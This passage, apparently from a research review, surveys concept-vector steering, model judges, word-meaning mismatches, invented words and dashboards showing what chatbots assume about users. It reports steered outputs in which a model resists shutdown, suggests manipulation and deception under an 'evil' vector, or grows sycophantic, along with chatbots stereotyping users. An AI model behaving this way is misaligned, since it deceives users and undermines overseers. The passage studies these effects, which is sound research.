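If chance would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.62 means that the judge and the majority agreed on about 77% of the pairs. That agreement is decent, but the judge is far from interchangeable with the majority, even though its instructions included ten example pairs for each medium with the answers that human reviewers had agreed on. Zeng and colleagues give one figure for texts and pictures together, so the judge may have been noticeably better at one than the other.

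The comparison also covers only the quality the judge asks about. When Zeng and colleagues steered pictures with a French-versus-English vector computed only from sentences, the buildings became more ornate and the people looked more feminine. A judge that checks only whether a picture is "more French" would count this as a success.

Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 replies, some unsteered and the rest steered by one of four methods. The concepts were topics such as dog training, fishing and islands, not emotions. Raters gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, then relevance to the user's request, then how fully the concept was present. The raters and the model judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ranked the five conditions in the same order.

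People and the judge agreed much less on individual replies. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.548 for the presence of the concept and only 0.194 for fluency. People gave 77% of the replies the top score for fluency, while the judge gave 59% of them the middle score. When more than one person rated a reply, they chose the same score for the concept only 54.8% of the time, so no judge could match people closely on that question. Model judges therefore seem good enough for choosing between steering methods, but not for deciding whether a particular reply will strike a user as sad or formal.

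Xenos and colleagues told these raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the reply, because raters otherwise marked down replies in which it seemed out of place. That instruction makes sense for comparing people with a judge that follows the same rule, but the raters' first instinct was closer to what a user would care about. Someone who asks for a recipe doesn't want one full of remarks about dog training, even if the concept is fully present.

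### More of the concept, but not a better reply

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception or calm and fear. The only human input for each pair was a short description. Language models then wrote 2,000 stories, half for each side, and the researchers subtracted one side's average activations from the other's. The stories cost about 48 cents per pair.

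Vectors needed far fewer stories to fit their labels well than to become stable. With only eight stories per side, a vector could separate new stories fairly well. But two vectors for the same pair, each made from a different set of eight stories per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

To evaluate steering, a model judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept (c), relevance to the prompt (i) and fluency (f). The researchers combined the ratings with the harmonic mean,

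H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and set H to 0 if any rating was 0. A reply with the ratings 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, while one with the ratings 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, even though it expresses less of the concept. As the steering strength rose, expression went up and both relevance and fluency went down. At the highest strength, 47% of the replies from Qwen3-8B were highly repetitive when the researchers steered it towards the second concept in each pair. In one, the model was supposed to resist being shut down, and it produced a long string of sentences that nearly all began "I do not have any".

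No human readers rated these replies, and some of the published examples don't match their labels well. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards "calm" and asked whether the future would be better than today, the reply opened with "I'm excited to share". The "humor" vector produced a reassuring, friendly message to a friend who was moving away, but it contained no jokes.

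## When the model and the user mean different things by the same word

A mismatch like the one between the "calm" vector and its excited reply can also arise without a vector, when the user just types the word. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept Alignment* that two parties can share a word without sharing a concept. An image classifier, for example, can learn to associate "wolf" with the snow behind the wolves. People also differ, slightly over "apple" and much more over "democracy", but they have enough common experience to talk through the difference.

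### What "enthusiastic" does to a reply

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, search for such mismatches systematically. They use the term operational semantics for the way a phrase in the prompt changes a model's output. Their method, TED (thesaurus error detector), builds two tables of phrase pairs. One records which phrases change the output in similar ways, and the other records which phrases people expect to. Pairs on which the tables contradict each other are candidate failures.

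To fill in the model's table for a phrase such as "enthusiastic", the researchers:

1. have the model answer 100 ethical questions;
2. ask it to edit each answer to be more enthusiastic;
3. go back to the plain request "Edit RESPONSE" and calculate which tiny change to the numbers that represent the word "Edit" would do most to make the enthusiastic version more probable.

The result is a vector for the phrase w:

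e(w) = average over the 100 questions of ∇ log p(o | x).

x is the plain request, o is the edited answer the model wrote when the request contained the phrase, and p is the probability the model assigns to that answer after the plain request. The gradient ∇ works as in TCAV but is taken over the numbers for "Edit". Moving "Edit" in the direction e(w) should therefore have roughly the same effect as adding the phrase. Nobody has to supply examples of enthusiastic writing, because the model's own edits define the word.

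The method then compares phrases by the cosine similarity of their vectors. If the vector for "enthusiastic" were (3, 4) and the one for "dishonest" were (4, 3), their similarity would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The table marks a pair as similar above one threshold, dissimilar below another, and neutral in between. Jones and colleagues tested two small open models and set the thresholds at 0.93 and −0.1 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and at 0.98 and −0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The pair in this example would count as similar for Mistral and neutral for Llama 3.

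Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk filled in the second table, after passing a written test meant to exclude anyone who answered at random or with the help of AI. Labelling all 27,084 pairs would have cost too much, so they labelled only 1,260 that the models' tables had marked as similar or dissimilar. For each pair, three workers considered a request to edit a text to make it, for example, clearer, and said whether a result that was also more "existential" would be expected, unexpected or neither. An answer counted only if all three agreed. GPT-4 filled in a second, cheaper version of the table.

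The tables can differ in two ways. An unexpected side effect occurs when the model treats two qualities as similar but people don't expect one to bring the other. An inadequate update occurs when people do expect this but the model doesn't treat the qualities as similar, as when asking for a "thorough" text doesn't make it more detailed.

### How often the clashes came true

A clash between two tables is only a prediction. To test one, Jones and colleagues gave the model 100 new prompts, each with and without the first word, and had GPT-4 judge which output better matched the second word. The model edited its answers to ethical questions in one task and wrote blog posts, letters and similar pieces in the other.

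| Model and task | Word in the prompt | Quality judged | Outputs with the word judged higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, writing | enthusiastic | dishonest | 97% |
| Llama 3, writing | humorous | inaccurate | 100% |
| Mistral, editing | value of freedom | manipulative | 85% |
| Mistral, editing | witty | harassing | 78% |
| Mistral, editing | value of equality | unethical | 9% |
| Llama 3, editing | brotherly | hateful | 2% |

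The last two rows are false alarms. The method had flagged both pairs, but the edits rarely had the predicted effect.

With the human table, the side effects that TED predicted came true in 67% to 86% of cases on average, depending on the model and task. The rate was 37% to 48% for a baseline that picked at random from pairs that people had called unexpected, without using the model's table. The baseline did no better than chance, because if a word had no effect on the quality in question, the judge would pick each version about half the time, or less often if it declared some ties. The model's table evidently contains information about side effects. Inadequate updates were rarer and harder to predict, and those predictions came true in 28% to 62% of cases on average.

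A rate of 97% means that the judge found the enthusiastic article more dishonest than the plain one in 97% of comparisons. A slight exaggeration was enough, so the articles didn't necessarily contain lies. In one published example, Llama 3 wrote about the James Webb Space Telescope. The plain article described the telescope in general terms, while the enthusiastic one announced the "mind-boggling" news of water vapour on Mars as a possible sign of life, which could mislead a reader. In another, the article judged more unpleasant was a "playful" one that told wildlife photographers not to sneak up on animals "like a ninja", which few readers would mind. The prompts also asked for "maximally" enthusiastic or playful writing, so an ordinary request would probably have milder side effects.

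Jones and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4, with human annotators on 200 pairs of outputs. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 84% of the pairs, and a single annotator agreed with that majority on 91%. The 91% is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. When all three annotators agreed, GPT-4 gave the same answer 97% of the time. The check covered only two pairs of words, and annotators might have disagreed more on subtler pairs.

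A bigger problem is how the researchers defined "unexpected". They told workers to call a change unexpected whenever it made the text worse, for example by making it insulting. Many jokes come at somebody's expense, but a worker who thought a "humorous" edit might well be more demeaning was still supposed to answer "unexpected". Some of the clashes therefore show that the model did something undesirable rather than surprising.

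The researchers also note that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so the table can't show that edits for "intelligent" always make a text more engaging while edits for "engaging" don't always make it more intelligent. They add that each phrase has one vector regardless of context, and that the annotators' labels could be better. The age and size of the models are another limit. Both models date from 2023 or 2024, and the rates in the table may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

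The method is still useful for anyone who puts words on sliders, because it tests for a failure that checks of label fit miss. Llama 3's "enthusiastic" articles were enthusiastic, so a judge asked only about enthusiasm would have passed them. TED can help identify other qualities to ask about. Jones and colleagues also propose replacing words that have bad side effects, for instance using "energetic" instead of "enthusiastic".

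### When users disagree with each other

Requiring three workers to agree makes the human table more reliable, but it removes the words that people understand differently. No single vector can match what every user means by those words. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in film recommender systems, before chatbots were in wide use, in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems using Concept Activation Vectors*.

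Such a system uses past ratings to learn one list of numbers for each film and one for each user, and combines the two lists to predict new ratings. Some users also tag films with words such as "funny" or "violent". Göpfert and colleagues call these soft attributes, because no authority decides which films have them. They use the tagged films to compute a concept activation vector for each word, much as Kim and colleagues did for stripes.

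The researchers distinguish two kinds of disagreement. In subjectivity of degree, two people may agree on which of two films is more violent but draw the line for "violent" at different points. One vector can serve both people if each has a personal threshold. To find that vector, the researchers compare films only within one person's tags. If someone tagged one film "violent" and gave another film only other tags, the first should score higher. In subjectivity of sense, people rank the films differently because they use the word differently. For example, one person uses "funny" for slapstick and another for dry political satire.

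Suppose each film is described by just two numbers, its slapstick and satire scores. Film A is (5, 1) and film B is (1, 5). Slapstick fans call A funny but not B, and satire fans do the opposite. A single vector for "funny" has to rank A above B, rank B above A or tie them, so it will be wrong for at least one group. With two vectors, (1, 0) for slapstick fans and (0, 1) for satire fans, each group gets the ranking it expects.

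The researchers don't know in advance which users belong to which group. They start with a provisional division, compute a vector for each group, and move each user to the group whose vector correctly ranks the most of that user's film pairs. They repeat these steps until the groups stop changing, which took at most five rounds. To decide how many senses a word has, they start with one and keep adding another as long as the rankings improve noticeably.

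To check that this finds real senses, they created tags whose senses they already knew. They merged the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into a single tag, "funny", which each user applied in only one of the three senses. They did the same with other groups of tags. For comparison, they included film genres, on which people mostly agree, and a tag for whether a film's release year was odd or even, which should be unrelated to taste. The table shows the share of film pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

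| Tag | One vector | Separate vectors for groups |
|---|---|---|
| "Funny" (three merged senses) | 70.5% | 87.4% |
| "Relationship" (three merged senses) | 63.4% | 84.0% |
| Horror (genre) | 79.0% | 83.3% |
| Odd or even release year | 50.5% | 59.3% |

The merged tags gained 17 to 21 points, but the release year also gained nearly 9, although it doesn't have multiple senses. Extra vectors can always fit some accidental patterns in the data, so a small improvement isn't evidence that a word has several meanings.

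Göpfert and colleagues also used a dataset in which 100 people compared films on 60 soft attributes, such as whether one film was more violent than another. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Allowing several senses per word raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.39 when the vectors were computed from other users' tags. But they assigned each rater to the sense that best explained that rater's own answers, so part of the rise would appear even if the extra senses were arbitrary. The correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.67 when the vectors were computed from the same kind of comparisons the raters made, and they found about four senses per word on average.

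Göpfert and colleagues also simulated users who respond to recommendations with requests such as "more funny" or "less violent". The recommendations improved over successive requests, and in one simulation with invented data, separating the senses of an ambiguous tag helped. In the simulation based on real film ratings, each simulated user's meaning for a word exactly matched the system's vector for it, so misunderstandings could not occur. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs testing with real users' requests.

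Nobody has tags from thousands of users showing what each means by an "empathetic" reply. The researchers also suggest asking a new user a few questions, such as which of two books is more thought-provoking, and a designer could adapt this approach to empathy. The answers might show whether a user who disputes an "empathetic" score, as some did in the 246-person trial described later, has a higher threshold or a different idea of empathy. Moving the threshold would help only if the user's threshold is higher.

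### Inventing a word for what the model means

Been Kim, who had led the work on concept activation vectors, later co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which proposes the more radical remedy of giving mach ​ines' concepts new names. The paper argues from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people who see a familiar word used for a machine's concept may assume more agreement than there is. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give such a unit a new name, to remind everyone that what it tracks probably differs from what we mean by sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

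One proposal is to create new words, some to teach a model a human concept and others to let people refer to a machine's concept. The method adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The rest of the model stays the same, so it handles prompts without the new word as before. Unlike a slider, the word can be part of a sentence, as in "Give me a response that is extremely" followed by the new word.

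In their first, small experiments, they asked the language model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target even after 100 guesses. A new word trained to mean "different from before" made its guesses much more varied. Another new word stood for replies that Gemma rated highly. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, Gemma gave an effusive recipe, but asked for one that was "extremely not" this word, it refused. On average, it rated the "extremely" replies 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" replies 3.2. Using this word, they found that Gemma ranks refusals low, but they still had to explain that to people in ordinary English.

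In a larger follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple qualities in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma. They asked Gemma questions about each new word, had a stronger model turn Gemma's answers into a plain English description, and put that description into the prompt in place of the word. They scored both the words and the descriptions by how much of the gap between Gemma's usual replies and the training examples each closed.

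| Quality | New word | Plain-English description |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% |
| Short | 105% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% |
| Average | 92% | 83% |

The new words' apparent advantage comes almost entirely from the "like" row. Without it, the new words average 90% and the descriptions 92%. The description for "like" may have done so badly because it asked for a solitary, slightly awkward tone and listed the word as only one of several fillers to use frequently. Anyone who knew what they wanted could have told the model to use "like" as often as possible, which is the instruction the researchers used to create their training examples.

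The strongest evidence that models use words differently from people came from a chance discovery. Gemma gave "lack" when asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. No English speaker would ask for "a lack answer" to get a short one, but when the researchers did, Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. TED couldn't have found this one because it compares only phrases its users thought to include.

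### Whether ordinary words and examples are enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim raise the objection that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express any concept that lacks a name. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", people would have to spell out the idea every time and couldn't form "houseboat". This reply is about convenience and doesn't show whether a description plus a few examples would convey the same meaning.

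For qualities that people can already describe, ordinary words mostly worked better than newly trained ones in the experiments. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained new words for five more complex concepts, such as references to islands. On a scale from 0 to 2, replies with the new words averaged 1.79, and the training examples, which Gemma had written from plain descriptions of the concepts, averaged 1.82. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) directly compared new words with plain instructions in Mistral 7B Instruct. For short answers, a new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the plain instruction 85.7%.

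Park and colleagues also found that their two new words combined badly. When they used both in one request, the score for child-friendliness dropped to 23.4%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained their words in a wider variety of sentences, which raised the average score for requests with two new words from 52% to 76%. Combining with other words is supposed to be a main advantage of a new word over a description, but it seems to require extra training.

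A capable enough model can also learn a word from examples alone. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues gave a model ten questions in a prompt, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and told it to work out what an invented word meant. Averaged over five of the qualities in the table, this closed 46% of the gap for the small Gemma model, but 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) similarly found that five language models could define only 13% to 30% of newly coined Korean words from the last year their training data covered, yet could infer a meaning from a single use.

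Examples worked less well for a quality that has no everyday name. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues wanted Gemma to give answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with a trained word. They didn't report this test for a larger model, which might have learned more from the examples.

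That kind of concept is the strongest reason to invent a new word, but people have to be able to understand the word too. None of these experiments tested whether users could learn a new word and predict what it would do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite an encouraging precedent, in which researchers taught four top chess grandmasters concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero. Grandmasters are very different from non-specialist users, though, and most people would at first find an invented label on a slider harder to understand than a slightly wrong English one.

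### Repairing a word in conversation

When people misunderstand each other, they usually point to an example or explain what they meant rather than invent a word. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) want interfaces to support this kind of repair. Their main example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". This could mean bright colours and cartoons, which the AI system adds, or bold shapes and less text, which the person had imagined.

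The user usually writes another prompt, such as "make it less childish", but has to guess where the system's interpretation went wrong, and the new prompt may spoil parts of the poster that were already right. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the system should instead show its interpretation in a form the user can correct. They break an interpretation down into the attributes that matter (such as colour or amount of text), the preferred value of each, how they depend on one another, any constraints, and the order of priority. Two people can disagree about any of these. They may prefer different values, such as large or small letters, or one of them may not have considered an attribute, such as legibility, at all.

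The user can then correct the interpretation by adding information about the situation, for example that people will see the poster from across a school hallway. They can also offer a contrast, such as "more like a children's museum than a birthday party", which can change the colours, lettering and pictures together. Or they can edit the interpretation directly, for example to put readability above novelty. The exchange continues until any remaining difference in meaning no longer matters for the task.

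The proposal suits the problems in this section better than a fixed label does, because it can handle a user whose meaning is unusual or changes along the way, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework through more than 200 hours of discussion, compared it with breakdowns reported for earlier systems, and illustrated it with worked examples from teaching materials, creative coding and essay writing. These examples can show that the moves are possible, but not that ordinary users would choose the right one or get a better poster in less time. The 3D slider trial by Wang and colleagues offers a little support, since narrower words helped four of the six students.

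The interpretation on the screen may also not be the one the system acts on. Subramonyam and colleagues say they don't assume it reveals the model's internal state. A system could display "simple shapes" as its interpretation of "appealing" and still draw cartoons. Replacing "appealing" in the request with the stated interpretation and checking whether the poster stays the same would reveal the mismatch. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues used this kind of substitution test for their new words.

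## TalkTuner: showing users what a chatbot assumes about them

A chatbot may describe one interpretation of the user but act on another. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by reading the interpretation from the model's activations. Their prototype, TalkTuner, put a dashboard beside an ordinary chat window. The dashboard showed what the chatbot assumed about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updated as the conversation went on. Users could also change an assumption and see how the replies changed. TalkTuner was the first display of concept labels built for people chatting with a language model. Its labels describe the user, whereas the later chart by Karny and colleagues describes the chatbot.

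### Two sets of classifiers

Training linear classifiers for this purpose requires conversations labelled with facts about the user, and real ones are scarce. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model play the users, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. The labels covered four age groups, from child to older adult, two genders, three levels of education and three of socioeconomic status. The team initially included a third gender category, non-binary, but dropped it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up to the dashboard, that the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused being non-binary with sexual orientation. Without that category, the dashboard could never show a non-binary user a correct gender label.

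To read an attribute, the program adds an unfinished sentence after the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and records the model's activations at the end of that sentence. To complete it, the model would have to name the user's age, so information about age should be easy to find in those activations. A classifier then turns them into a percentage for each category. The added sentence doesn't become part of the chat.

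The control classifiers use the activations at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to write its reply. To change the assumed gender to "male", the program steers with the control classifier's "male" weights at several layers. The direction that helps the model name a user's gender is probably not quite the one it uses to recommend clothes, which would explain why the reading classifiers were more accurate but steered less well. The percentage on the dashboard and the control beside it depend on different vectors, even though they have the same label.

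### What 98% accuracy establishes

The classifiers' accuracy on new role-played conversations looks like strong evidence that the model represents information about its user. To test how much of that accuracy was possible without the model, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the text alone, using counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences.

| Attribute | Reading classifier | Control classifier | Text-only classifier |
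|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% |

All four reading classifiers are within the margin of error of the text-only one, and all four control classifiers score below it. Garg calls the text-only result a floor. He measures what a classifier adds by the share of the remaining distance that it covers:

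U = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

With the rounded figures, U is (0.94 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92) = 0.25 for gender and (0.96 − 0.97)/(1 − 0.97) ≈ −0.33 for education. A difference of one or two points changes U a lot when the floor is this high, so Garg relies on the plain comparison instead.

The baseline is high because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute. A model told to play an elderly user will mention grandchildren or retirement, which a classifier can detect just by counting words. When Garg trained the text-only classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on the Llama model's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's manner of playing each role. He concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model has an internal representation of its user.

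Steering is better evidence, because we wouldn't expect a direction that merely reflected the wording to change the replies in a sensible way. In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues extended the work to several open chatbots and used causal mediation analysis, which tests whether the user's attribute changes the internal representation and whether changing that representation changes the output. They changed the representation during replies to 120 requests and found the same effects as when they stated the attribute in the prompt. As they gradually raised the socioeconomic status in the representation, the chatbot suggested increasingly expensive items.

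TalkTuner's classifiers, trained only on role-played users, also correctly identified the writer's gender in 89.5% of Reddit comments whose writers had reported it. This shows that the method isn't limited to artificial text, though a text-only classifier might also do well on those comments.

### Nineteen people and three interfaces

Nineteen people tried the 2024 prototype. Each used three versions: a plain chat window, one that added the dashboard, and one that also let them change what the dashboard showed. They asked for help choosing a party outfit, planning a trip and creating an exercise plan. A chatbot has some reason to consider who is making these requests, but it can easily fall back on stereotypes when it does.

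The match between the dashboard's guesses and what participants reported about themselves is the only result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The guesses became more accurate as conversations continued and the chatbot had more information about the user.

Participants reported feeling more in control when they could change the chatbot's assumptions about them, but the study did not test whether the dashboard helped people predict the next reply or get a better exercise plan. With 19 participants, a percentage has a margin of error of up to about 22 points either way, so small differences between the three versions would mean little.

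Participants' remarks while using the dashboard are the most interesting part of the study, but the weakest evidence of how common a reaction is. Participants liked seeing the chatbot's assumptions. Some were uncomfortable when they noticed that changing an assumption changed the replies along stereotyped lines. Participants' comments on trust were mixed. A plain chat window would have hidden the stereotyping, because a user normally sees only the reply written for one assumed person. Changing the assumptions let users compare replies, which was useful even to those who didn't want to be treated as a different age or gender.

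### A label with a fact behind it

Users can check this display against what they know about themselves, such as their age and education, which they can't do with a "sycophantic" or "empathetic" score. If the dashboard labels a 25-year-old an "older adult", she can tell that something is wrong without training in machine learning and without sharing the designer's idea of what an older adult is.

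A user whom the dashboard wrongly labels an older adult can't tell whether the error is the chatbot's or the classifier's. The chatbot may have assumed she is older, in which case the dashboard correctly shows its mistake. Or the chatbot may have guessed her age correctly and the classifier misread that guess. A correct label is also ambiguous, because the classifier may be picking up cues that the chatbot ignores.

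Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, separate the two questions by measuring the chatbot's "revealed belief", meaning what its replies assume about the user. They added a request whose answer depends on the attribute, such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" for nationality, and used a model to judge what the reply assumed. For gender, they asked for a Wikipedia-style summary box or an obituary of the user. They then trained a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the user from the chatbot's activations. In real conversations from the PRISM dataset, the decoder's answer matched the user's true gender 61% of the time and the chatbot's revealed belief 73% of the time. Checking the decoder only against users' true gender would therefore underrate how well it detects the chatbot's assumptions.

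A user could apply the technique by asking the chatbot for a short biography of herself and comparing it with the dashboard. But the request can create the assumption it is meant to reveal. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found requests without a heavy bias only for gender, and only in the smaller of their two models.

Asking the chatbot outright is less useful. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three newer open models on conversations built from templates to control exactly what the user revealed. When users said nothing about their identity but mentioned stereotyped foods, hobbies or traits, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?" But for users with stereotypically Asian interests, the classifier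 for Gemma 2 predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. The classifiers had learned from plain introductions, such as "I am a 16-year-old", so stereotypes in their training examples can't explain the result.

The chatbots sometimes followed a stereotype even when it contradicted what the user had said. In the researchers' opening example, a man introduces himself as male and talks about designing clothes, and Gemma infers that he is a woman. Llama 3.1 generally retained introductions better, but its classifier still indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of such conversations. A display is useful here because the user knows the right answer and would otherwise have no sign that the chatbot had it wrong.

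Correcting the label also worked. After steering towards the stated group, all three models rated that group as the most likely in more than 77% of conversations. When users had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and the models' stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A dashboard can apparently offer "treat me as a woman" more reliably than "don't assume anything", though many people might prefer the second option.

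### Ordinary conversations reveal less

The role-played conversations were written to reflect the user's attributes, but real users very rarely state theirs outright. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of real conversations, PRISM and a larger one from India and the United States, whose participants had reported their own attributes. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of two open models generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The best scores were around 70 out of 100 even with only two equally common groups to choose from, and around 40 with all the groups included.

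Simply asking a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, did not solve the problem. It identified gender correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the most common gender. For age, education, ethnicity, religion and marital status, it did worse than always guessing the most common category. It answered "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

These scores are hard to reconcile with 89.5% for Reddit users. The Reddit writers may have revealed more about their lives than people who were paid to chat with a model about a controversial topic or a café. The number of comments per person could also explain some of the difference. Whatever the reason, a display for everyday use should be able to show that the chatbot's guesses about the user are very uncertain, instead of always ranking some category first.

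### The trouble with social class

Users can't check the dashboard's label for socioeconomic status in the way they can check the other three. A doctoral student with rich parents and a small income could call herself lower, middle or upper class, depending on whether she thinks of her earnings, her education or her upbringing. If the dashboard shows "lower", she may disagree but be unable to say that it is wrong. Göpfert and colleagues found the same problem with "funny" films, though here the label describes the person reading it.

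The label may also misname what the model tracks. Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2026 study added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the real conversations, then used nearly every feature they could measure in a conversation to predict the advice. Topic mattered most. Llama 3.1 recommended higher salaries to people who had talked about luxury travel and lower ones to people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search. A statistical model built on these features explained 77.5% of the variation in the recommended salaries.

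The differences between demographic groups were much smaller. Where they were statistically significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and $571 at most, while individual conversations could shift a recommendation by as much as $20,000. The researchers didn't test social class, so the comparison is indirect. Still, a classifier for "socioeconomic status" could easily be responding to how much the user seems willing to spend today. That would explain the rising prices in Chen and colleagues' steering test as well as class does. "Expects you to want: cheap / mid-range / expensive" would be a more cautious label, and users could check it against what they want.

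Groups also differ in what they talk about. Younger people in PRISM asked more about finding a job, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. A dashboard that showed only age could display a correct guess without showing the reason for the advice.

### What a correct guess is evidence of

Correct labels are stronger evidence that the display works when the user doesn't fit the model's default labels. A program that picked categories at random would match a user on all four attributes only 1 time in 72 (1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3). But a program that always answered "adult, male, college-educated, middle class" would be right about many of the men who try such a prototype, and wrong about everyone else on at least one attribute.

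Even then, it is evidence that the display works and that the chatbot has picked up something about the user, but not a reason to trust the chatbot's advice. A user might reasonably trust the system less after finding that it had worked out her age without being told. A correct guess can also lead to a worse answer if the chatbot writes for a stereotype. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. That standard would allow simpler vocabulary for a child but not a lower salary recommendation for someone who once asked about cheap hotels.

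A user can apply this test to her own request by changing the assumed attribute on the dashboard and asking again. In 2026, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested a simpler approach, instructing the chatbot to ignore who the user is, but it reduced the differences only for political questions.

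## Trait charts for people designing a chatbot: the 80-person study

Unlike TalkTuner's users, someone designing a chatbot has no known fact to check a label against, especially before the first conversation. Karny and colleagues built their chart for this situation. On platforms such as Character.AI, people create chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. A prompt to "be supportive" can also produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea, and the designer may notice only after long use. The chart is meant to show such side effects before anyone starts chatting.

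### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the method used to compute the chart's scores. The method needs only a trait's name and a short description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. A language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, instructions for a judge, and 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt. A judge model discards answers that lack the trait when the prompt encourages it or show the trait when the prompt discourages it. The vector is the difference between the studied model's mean activations for the two remaining groups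 of answers.

In the paper's first main check, the researchers steered a model by adding trait vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector for "evil" at a strength of 0.5 made the model's advice slightly less ethical. At 1.5 the model suggested manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it wrote extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Sycophancy and hallucination also increased gradually. In the second check, the researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply, and found that it predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. A chart for designers depends on this second result. A model judge scored the replies, and Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, note that the original team had validated the judge against human ratings.

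The steering result also holds for other models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3-7B towards four traits, got similar results with Apertus-8B, and found high agreement between their judge and people. But the method can fail if a model refuses to show the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi couldn't build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model wouldn't write the evil replies needed for the subtraction.

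### From a system prompt to a circular chart

Karny and colleagues used the small Llama model because it was fast enough to update a chart while someone waited. They chose five traits that a designer might care about (empathy, sociality, encouragement, funniness and formality) and three that matter for safety (sycophancy, hallucination and toxicity). The model responded to 40 situations under each of ten system prompts, giving 400 replies per trait. GPT-4.1-mini rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers kept replies rated above 50 if the prompt had asked for the trait, and below 50 if it had asked for the opposite. This filter is lenient, since a reply rated 51 counts as much towards "empathetic" as one rated 95.

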